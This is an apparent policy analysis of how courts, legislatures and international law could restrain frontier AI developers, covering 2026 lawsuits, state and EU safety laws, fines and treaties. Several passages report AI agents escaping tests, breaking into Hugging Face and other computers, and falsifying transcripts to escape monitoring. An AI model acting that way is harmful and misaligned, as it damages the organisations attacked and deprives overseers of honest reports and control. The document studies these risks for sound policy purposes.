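Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on AI testing and liability for the new session, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators to override. State legislatures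 may act sooner, and most tort law is state law.

The criminal penalties in Hawley and Murphy's bill would partly address the problem of companies that can't pay. Murphy says the heads of big AI companies could go to prison, and a company's bankruptcy wouldn't spare its executives from that. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block attempted hacking offences, so a court might be able to stop an agent before it did any damage.

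## Lawsuits to halt development before harm occurs

Damages come after a harm, but a judge can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop before anyone is hurt. A company that disobeys risks heavy fines. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a California court to stop five AI developers from building more capable systems. Florida and eight other states had already asked courts for narrower limits on OpenAI. By mid-November, no court was reported to have granted any of these requests.

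### The case against five developers

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is based on a California statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company that breaks another law in the course of business can also be sued under this statute.

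According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI Unit* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

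The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating California's policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. That policy could also help the defendants, because a state that promotes safe development presumably expects companies to develop frontier AI.

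The claim about hacking is the closest to existing law, since hacking is already illegal. The plaintiffs also allege specific incidents, including that AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. The claim about AGI is much more ambitious. No California statute forbids developing AGI, so the court would have to accept that trying to develop it is itself unfair or a nuisance.

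The plaintiffs want an order immediately barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The order would also stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the order would last long enough for safety measures to catch up.

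A judge enforcing a freeze on models more capable than today's would have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that is better at mathematics but worse at biology. The freeze also wouldn't cover models at or below today's level, including those that ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the suit may well meet this requirement.

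No defendant had filed a response by 13 November. Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately reply to reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### The executives' own estimates

The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders to show that the companies knew of the danger. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. The plaintiffs add that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

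In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010. It held that a speculative fear of future harm gave no right to sue, and that the US government, one of the defendants, did not control the collider. The physicists responsible for the collider had said it was safe. A lawsuit to halt AI development would differ because some of the people building AI say it may not be safe, and a company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist.

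But the statements are better evidence of what executives believed than of how large the danger is. Altman added that "in the meantime, there will be great companies created", so he may have been half joking. Amodei's figure covers everything that might go badly with AI, whoever builds it and whenever it happens. The judge needs to estimate only the chance that these five companies' next models will do serious harm before the case ends. Amodei's view is also weak evidence against Meta, whose chief executive has written that AI will benefit humanity.

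Florida can point to a more specific statement from Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board. In September, he said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though he did not quantify the risk. He added that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*.

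If using such warnings in court makes companies lose lawsuits, executives may stop speaking candidly, and the public would learn less about the danger. A judge could reduce this problem by relying mainly on test results and incident records, which companies can't avoid producing just by keeping quiet in interviews.

### What a judge has to weigh

To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff has to win the case first. In 2008, in a dispute about whales and the US Navy's use of sonar, the Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff in a federal court must show to get a preliminary one:

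- The plaintiff will probably win the case.
- Without the order, the plaintiff will probably suffer irreparable harm.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides favours the order.
- The order is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm had to be likely, rejecting a lower court's view that a possibility of such harm could be enough.

The suits against AI developers are in state courts, which have their own versions of this test. California judges consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. Florida argues that under its consumer protection law it needs only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can establish by showing that it will probably win. If Florida is right, it wouldn't have to prove irreparable harm separately.

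Harm is irreparable under this test if money paid later would not be an adequate remedy, so it need not be irreversible for humanity. A company that is about to lose a trade secret can show irreparable harm, for example. The plaintiffs should have little trouble showing that an AI takeover would be irreparable, but a lot of trouble showing that it is likely. More hacking by AI agents seems likely, but irreparable harm would be harder to show because companies can often repair the damage with money and new passwords.

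A freeze would also cause large hardships. The developers would lose revenue, patients might wait longer for new medicines, and California's government would suffer. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

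California courts normally require a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order was wrongly granted. Four nonprofits could not cover the losses of five of the richest companies in the world, so the judge would have to set a much smaller sum. State governments are generally exempt from this requirement, which makes them better placed to bring such cases.

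### A small chance of an immense harm

In 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win the case, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the court grants it. The California judge doesn't have to use this formula, but it shows why the nonprofits' case is difficult.

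If the nonprofits have a 20% chance of winning and a freeze during the case would cost the developers $100 billion, the right side of the formula is 0.8 × $100 billion, or $80 billion. The formula then favours a freeze only if the average harm without one is above $400 billion, because 20% of that is $80 billion. The table values each life at $10 million and assumes that a freeze would prevent all the harm.

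| Harm without a freeze | Average harm | Is the harm likely? | Does the formula favour a freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $50 billion in damage from hacking | $45 billion | Yes | No |
| 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people | $100 billion | No | No |
| 0.1% chance of human extinction | $80 trillion | No | Yes |

A judge who requires the harm to be likely would refuse a freeze in the last row, where the formula supports one most strongly. But the formula would also support a freeze if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 180,000, and requiring likely harm keeps such remote dangers out of court.

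A reasonable compromise would be for courts to require solid evidence that the danger is real, such as failed safety tests, and then accept a lower probability of harm when the potential harm is worse. California's test seems flexible enough to allow this, though a judge would be going well beyond the usual cases.

A judge could also issue a cheaper order. Instead of freezing development, the court could require outsiders to check the companies' containment before each large training run. If these checks cost $1 billion, the average harm prevented would have to exceed only $4 billion. The order would pass this test in all three rows even if it prevented just a tenth of the harm.

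### Narrower requests from the states

The states' requests are closer to this cheaper kind of order. The table compares them with the nonprofits' suit, as things stood in mid-November.

| | Nonprofits | Florida | Eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filed | 12 November | 28 September, in a suit begun in June | 14 October |
| Defendants | Five developers | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI |
| What the order would forbid | Systems more capable than each company's current best | New models without independent safeguards and approval | Self-improving models, unless OpenAI shows they are aligned |
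| Status | No response or ruling reported | Motion pending | Suits pending |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, first sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and alleged role in a mass shooting. His September motion also cited the danger of losing control of AI. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he noted calls by Altman and others for government action, and wrote that they had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

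OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI resumed training three days after Florida filed the motion. An order like the one Florida wants would have required someone outside the company to agree before training resumed. But Florida's law provides for injunctions that apply "throughout the state", so the order might not cover models OpenAI trains elsewhere.

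The eight states are Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts, mainly alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages users to hurt themselves or others. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states also want penalties, damages and the limit on self-improving models.

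This limit fits badly with the rest of the suits because judges usually match an order to the harm the plaintiff has proved, and evidence that a chatbot hurt teenagers does little to establish the dangers of automated AI research. The limit also puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, as the strong version of the precautionary principle would, so it might amount to a ban unless the judge accepted something less than proof. OpenAI's published reply, quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), describes the company's protections for young users but does not mention self-improvement.

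California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, may be better suited to an injunction. The state relies heavily on intrusions that have already happened, and it objects to the lack of safeguards, not to AI development itself. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

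### How well could courts prevent a disaster?

A court can order an unwilling company to stop. If the order covered all five developers, each would also know that the others would stop. Like a law, such an order would largely avoid the antitrust problem that four of them already face.

Judges can also order a company to hand over internal records and make its staff testify under oath. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, a judge could order the company to produce more.

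Judges can't start a case themselves, and few know much about training AI models. They would hear conflicting testimony from experts hired by each side. A judge could appoint an independent expert to check the companies' safeguards, but that person would then make most of the important decisions without having been elected or confirmed.

Courts can also be slow. Judges sometimes issue emergency orders within a day, but Florida's motion had been pending for more than six weeks when the nonprofits sued. A hearing and an appeal could easily take the two or three months that people have left after the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

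### Legislatures and foreign rivals

Many people would say that a decision this important belongs to elected legislators. Legislators can hear from everyone affected, hire expert staff and write rules for companies that nobody has sued. California judges can themselves decline a case under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, and the defendants will probably ask them to decline.

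The plaintiffs can answer that they are asking the court to apply laws legislators have already passed. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for Congress. Legislators could also replace a preliminary injunction with their own rules. This is a good argument for a short order that prevents an irreversible step while Congress considers the matter, but a much weaker one for leaving a judge in charge of AI development for years.

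The other common objection is that foreign developers would continue. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears falling behind China, and an American judge can't stop a Chinese company from training a model in China.

How much a court order would reduce the risk depends on how many developers it covers. Suppose five American developers and one foreign developer each have an independent 10% chance of causing an AI takeover, for a total risk of about 47%. If a court stopped all five American developers, only the foreign developer's 10% would remain, and the order would still reduce the total unless that developer's risk rose to 47% or more. If the court stopped only OpenAI, the total would fall to about 41%, and the other five could cancel that reduction by becoming slightly more reckless.

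The objection is therefore much stronger against Florida's motion than against the nonprofits' suit. The calculation leaves out other dangers, such as a foreign government using its lead in AI to dominate other countries. A judge could allow for these by letting the companies return to court and ask for changes if a foreign rival was about to overtake them.

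## Laws that place safety duties on developers

Legislators can impose duties in advance on every developer in their jurisdiction, whereas a judge can stop a dangerous project only after somebody sues and produces enough evidence. By the autumn of 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws about catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. The three American laws mainly require developers to write safety plans, follow them and report on the results. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks and letting the European Commission restrict a model before it does any damage. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing, and none of these laws requires a licence to train a model.

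### The four laws compared

| Law | Must the developer prevent harm? | Does it cover training and internal use? | Who must prove safety? | What can the authority do before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, it must assess and reduce the risks | Disputed for models not yet on the market | The developer assesses its own model, and the Commission can check | Demand information, test the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model |
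| California SB 53 | It must write a safety plan and follow it | Internal use, through the plan and confidential reports | Nobody before release; the state must prove a violation | Receive reports and seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Receive reports, seek fines and write more detailed rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California | An outside auditor checks that the developer complies | Register developers and receive reports |

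The laws identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's legislators expected the revenue threshold to need revision, warning in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

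The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's requirements for safety plans and audits do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the scenario described in *AI 2027*, people lose their last plausible chance to prevent a takeover in December 2027, a month before those requirements begin.

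### The EU's duty to reduce risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside hacking, harmful manipulation and help with chemical or biological weapons.

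A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier for developers to show that they are obeying the Act. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Meta refused in 2025. The Code describes loss of control as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes, so it covers most of what people fear in an AI takeover.

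A company that signs the Code agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, after allowing a margin of safety. This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. But because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, it could loosen them if it explained the change to the Commission.

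The company must also send the Commission a report on each new model before releasing it. This puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong version of the precautionary principle would. But the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to agree with the report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify these claims, for example about how much computing power a developer has used.

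### Plans and reports in the American states

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident could involve a model that evades its developer's control. This definition would cover a sudden takeover but not gradual disempowerment, which does not happen in a single incident.

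The law also covers models used inside the company. The developer's plan must address the risk that such a model will get around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), these summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. An earlier draft of the bill would have made developers publish risk assessments for internal models, but the California Legislature removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential. Officials might therefore learn of a dangerous internal model that the public doesn't know about, but the law doesn't let them order the company to stop using it.

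California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the rule would not have covered the intrusion on that basis. It might still have applied because developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified some of their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough.

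New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can enforce parts of it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went much further, barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals that version and replaces it with provisions close to California's law.

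The legislators knew that this left prevention largely to the companies, and declared in both states' laws that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A plan can still help, because a company that ignores its own plan breaks the law. But a company can avoid breaking the law this way by promising very little in its plan.

Illinois requires developers above the $500 million threshold to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this is a compliance audit, which examines whether the company is obeying the law, not whether the model is safe. An auditor could still catch a company that said it monitored its agents and didn't. This would make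 a takeover somewhat less likely, but a yearly check could easily miss a model that a company built and started using between two audits.

### The Commission's first questions

The Commission's powers came into force about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. In late August its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the questions about safety went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked, among other things, whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

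OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

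Companies have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thinks the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This seriously weakens any law that depends on reporting. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a reporting deadline would not have helped during that time. Regulators need to make companies monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

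By late November, more than three months after its powers began, the Commission was still gathering information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* had noted in the autumn that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. Careful investigation takes time, these were the Commission's first cases under its new powers, and it has few people to do the work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 of the AI Office's staff worked on AI safety before the new powers began. In a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, an investigation at this speed would probably end too late.

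The Commission is trying to rely less on what companies choose to disclose. It is building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, including Bengio, who can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. If these scientists had access to enough information, they could warn officials about dangers the officials had missed, before an accident happened.

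### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The text of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no authority over the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. If they are right, the Act does not cover the period in which a developer first learns what a new model can do.

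A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the Act covers the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would give the Commission authority only after containment had failed. That may be soon enough to deal with a stolen password, but it would be of little use against a system that nobody could recapture.

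The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that agents attacking a real company's computers are being tested in this way, but the argument seems weak. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test.

A better argument might be that the duty to reduce risk covers risks from a model's development. Suppose a company trains a model, runs it in a badly secured test and starts selling it six months later. The Commission could then argue that the company had breached its duties from the beginning, since the Code covers the whole life of a model. But this argument would be harder to use against OpenAI, which never planned to release the main model in the July tests.

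Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they keep in-house. The Act's introductory text suggests that a model counts as being on the market if a company's internal use of it is essential to a service the company sells. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot might qualify. No European court has decided this, and companies have good reason to contest it. Whether the Act covers internal models matters a great deal for an AI takeover, because in the *AI 2027* scenario the dangerous systems spend months doing research inside OpenBrain before anyone outside can use them.

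### Fines compared with the harm

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. That is 0.015% of the $10 trillion in damage in the earlier example, where an accident kills a million people.

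A fine can still be useful because the Commission can impose it for careless safety work before anyone is hurt, which is an important advantage over damages. If a developer that neglects its duties has a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine, its average loss is $750 million. In the earlier example, the developer faced an average loss of only $100 million from ordinary damages, which was too little to make it buy the $200 million safeguard. A fine like this would therefore lead it to buy the safeguard.

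But the average harm to society in that example was $10 billion, so the fine is still far too small to make a developer account for the whole risk. If making the model safe caused a delay that cost the developer $2 billion, the developer would save money by risking the fine. The regulator has also not yet fined anyone under these rules, so a 50% chance of the maximum fine is probably too high an estimate.

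The American fines are much smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Fines this low can't deter a large developer by themselves. A public finding that the company had lied about safety might cost it more, by driving away customers or helping someone sue it.

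Using the power to restrict or withdraw a model could cost its developer far more than a fine. If our developer made a fifth of its revenue in Europe and most of that depended on one model, losing that market for a year could cost it nearly $10 billion. This threat would be a strong deterrent to selling a dangerous model, but a weak one to using it only for the company's own research.

### The White House accord and the case against binding rules

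The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

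The accord covers some of the same matters as the Illinois law and applies sooner. Breaking the Illinois law can lead to legal action, but a company that dismisses its auditor under the accord risks only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That could matter to a company that wants government contracts, but the effect depends on how much the president cares about safety at the time. Two weeks before the signing, he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

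The Trump administration argues that binding rules would slow American companies while China kept developing AI. In December 2025 Trump also signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws, on the grounds that companies could not be expected to follow fifty different sets of rules.

The second argument has some force in general but is weak against these three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine finds them so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, although Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork. Writing a safety plan and reporting accidents also seem unlikely to make a company lose its lead over China. The argument about China is much stronger against a law that could delay a model for months, but it still depends on how dangerous the model is, because being first is no benefit if the developer loses control of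 the model.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and it might treat a broken public promise about safety as deception, which could give the accord some indirect legal effect. But the FTC has no safety standards for AI training to enforce.

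OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September. Democrats are preparing bills on testing and consumer safeguards, but the Congress elected in November cannot introduce legislation until it first meets in January 2027. The new bills could build on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. That act would bar companies from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It lapses when the new Congress begins, so a member would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

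### Which powers could stop a training run?

California's SB 53 gives state officials no power to order a developer to stop training a model. If a company's staff found that agents running on an early version had been hiding their activity, and the company decided to continue, officials could read its reports and sue for a fine if it had broken its own safety plan. To seek a halt, they would have to use older laws, such as the public nuisance law under which the state sued OpenAI in November.

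The European Commission has much broader powers than the states where most of the leading developers work. If it tests a model and finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to take measures to reduce the risk. It could argue that these include pausing the training run, but the developer would reply that an unfinished model is exempt. If the developer refused to pause, the Commission could only impose fines and restrict sales in Europe, because it has no power to shut down an American data centre.

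In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a developer whose model posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated models by their size even when companies used them for harmless purposes. That objection is reasonable against strict rules for every large model, but less convincing against a duty to be able to switch one off, which OpenAI struggled to do in July.

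Requiring a licence for the largest training runs would be the most direct solution, because the developer would have to show that it could contain a model before creating it. But officials would need the expertise to judge the evidence, and a small office might end up approving whatever the companies submitted. A more modest law could let a regulator suspend a training run for 30 days if agents escaped or deceived their monitors, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards. The regulator would have to prove only that the developer had lost control of a system it was supposed to contain, not that a takeover was likely. The regulator could investigate during the suspension, and a false alarm would delay the company by a month.

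## The legal duties of states and what governments have agreed

Legislatures can repeal AI safety laws or never pass them, but if international law already obliged states to reduce the danger, a government that did nothing would be acting illegally. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues that it does, relying mainly on the precautionary principle and the right to life. States also have a better-established duty not to let activities at home seriously harm other countries, which might lead to a similar conclusion. In practice, governments have agreed to much less. By late November 2026, the United States and China had promised to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents.

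### An argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so a state can't ignore a serious or irreversible threat just because scientists are uncertain about it.
2. The right to life requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them.
3. This duty covers dangers that private companies create and dangers that may never materialise.
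4. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce that risk.

The first claim is the most disputed. A general principle would bind even states that never signed a treaty containing it. Governments have written precaution into treaties on the climate, the oceans, wildlife and toxic chemicals. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend towards" making it customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they must. That trend did not yet make precaution binding. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it covered only the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite both in their footnotes but don't answer them at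 length.

The argument for extending the principle to AI is that environmental law was always partly about protecting human life. This is a good reason for states to accept the extension, but it doesn't show that they have. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is hard to argue that states feel bound to regulate when the state with the leading developers publicly rejects the idea.

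Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution obliges a state to act or only permits it to. Permission alone might help a government that restricted imports of AI products defend itself in a trade dispute, because the WTO's appeal judges accepted in a 2001 case about asbestos that a country may base its health rules on the views of a respected minority of scientists. But permission wouldn't help anyone make a reluctant government act. Druzin and colleagues would also like AI developers to bear the burden of proof, though they concede that this reading lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) declined to reverse the burden in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

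Their conclusion could hold without the first claim. If the right to life itself covers uncertain threats, states that accept this right already have a duty to deal with them.

### Companies and uncertain threats

Human rights law binds states directly, but not companies. Under United Nations principles, businesses should respect human rights, but these principles create no legal obligation. States, however, have a well-established duty to supervise companies. The European Court of Human Rights developed this duty in cases such as *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which followed a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private.

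It is less clear that the duty covers a threat as uncertain as an AI takeover. In a 1998 case about police protection, the same court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Druzin and colleagues think this test is too narrow for dangers to society as a whole. They rely on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee interprets the right to life as covering "reasonably foreseeable threats" and says a country can violate that right even if nobody dies.

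The cases give them less support than this general statement does. An expert report had warned the Turkish authorities about the methane two years before the explosion, so the danger was well understood. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders, who feared that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated their rights to family life and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could make the same defence about AI for as long as an AI takeover seemed years away.

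The threat from AI is more foreseeable than when Druzin and colleagues published their article in March 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow development. A court could reasonably decide that governments should now investigate the danger and require developers to contain their systems. It seems much less likely to order a ban, because judges leave states considerable freedom to choose their methods, and Druzin and colleagues do not specify what the regulation should contain.

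They prefer human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that hear complaints. However, these bodies cannot hear a victim's complaint against the United States or China, the two most important countries. The United States accepts the global treaty but not the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. China signed the treaty in 1998 but never ratified it. The right to life still binds both countries because it is also customary law, but a victim would need somewhere to bring a claim. The argument may be most useful in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because the European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints against the British government.

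The right to life also may not protect people from a takeover that leaves them alive. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment would have to rely on other rights, such as the right to take part in public affairs.

### Harm across borders

The duty not to harm other countries has a longer history. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation, even though the smelter was privately owned, and limited the smelter's emissions. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another country.

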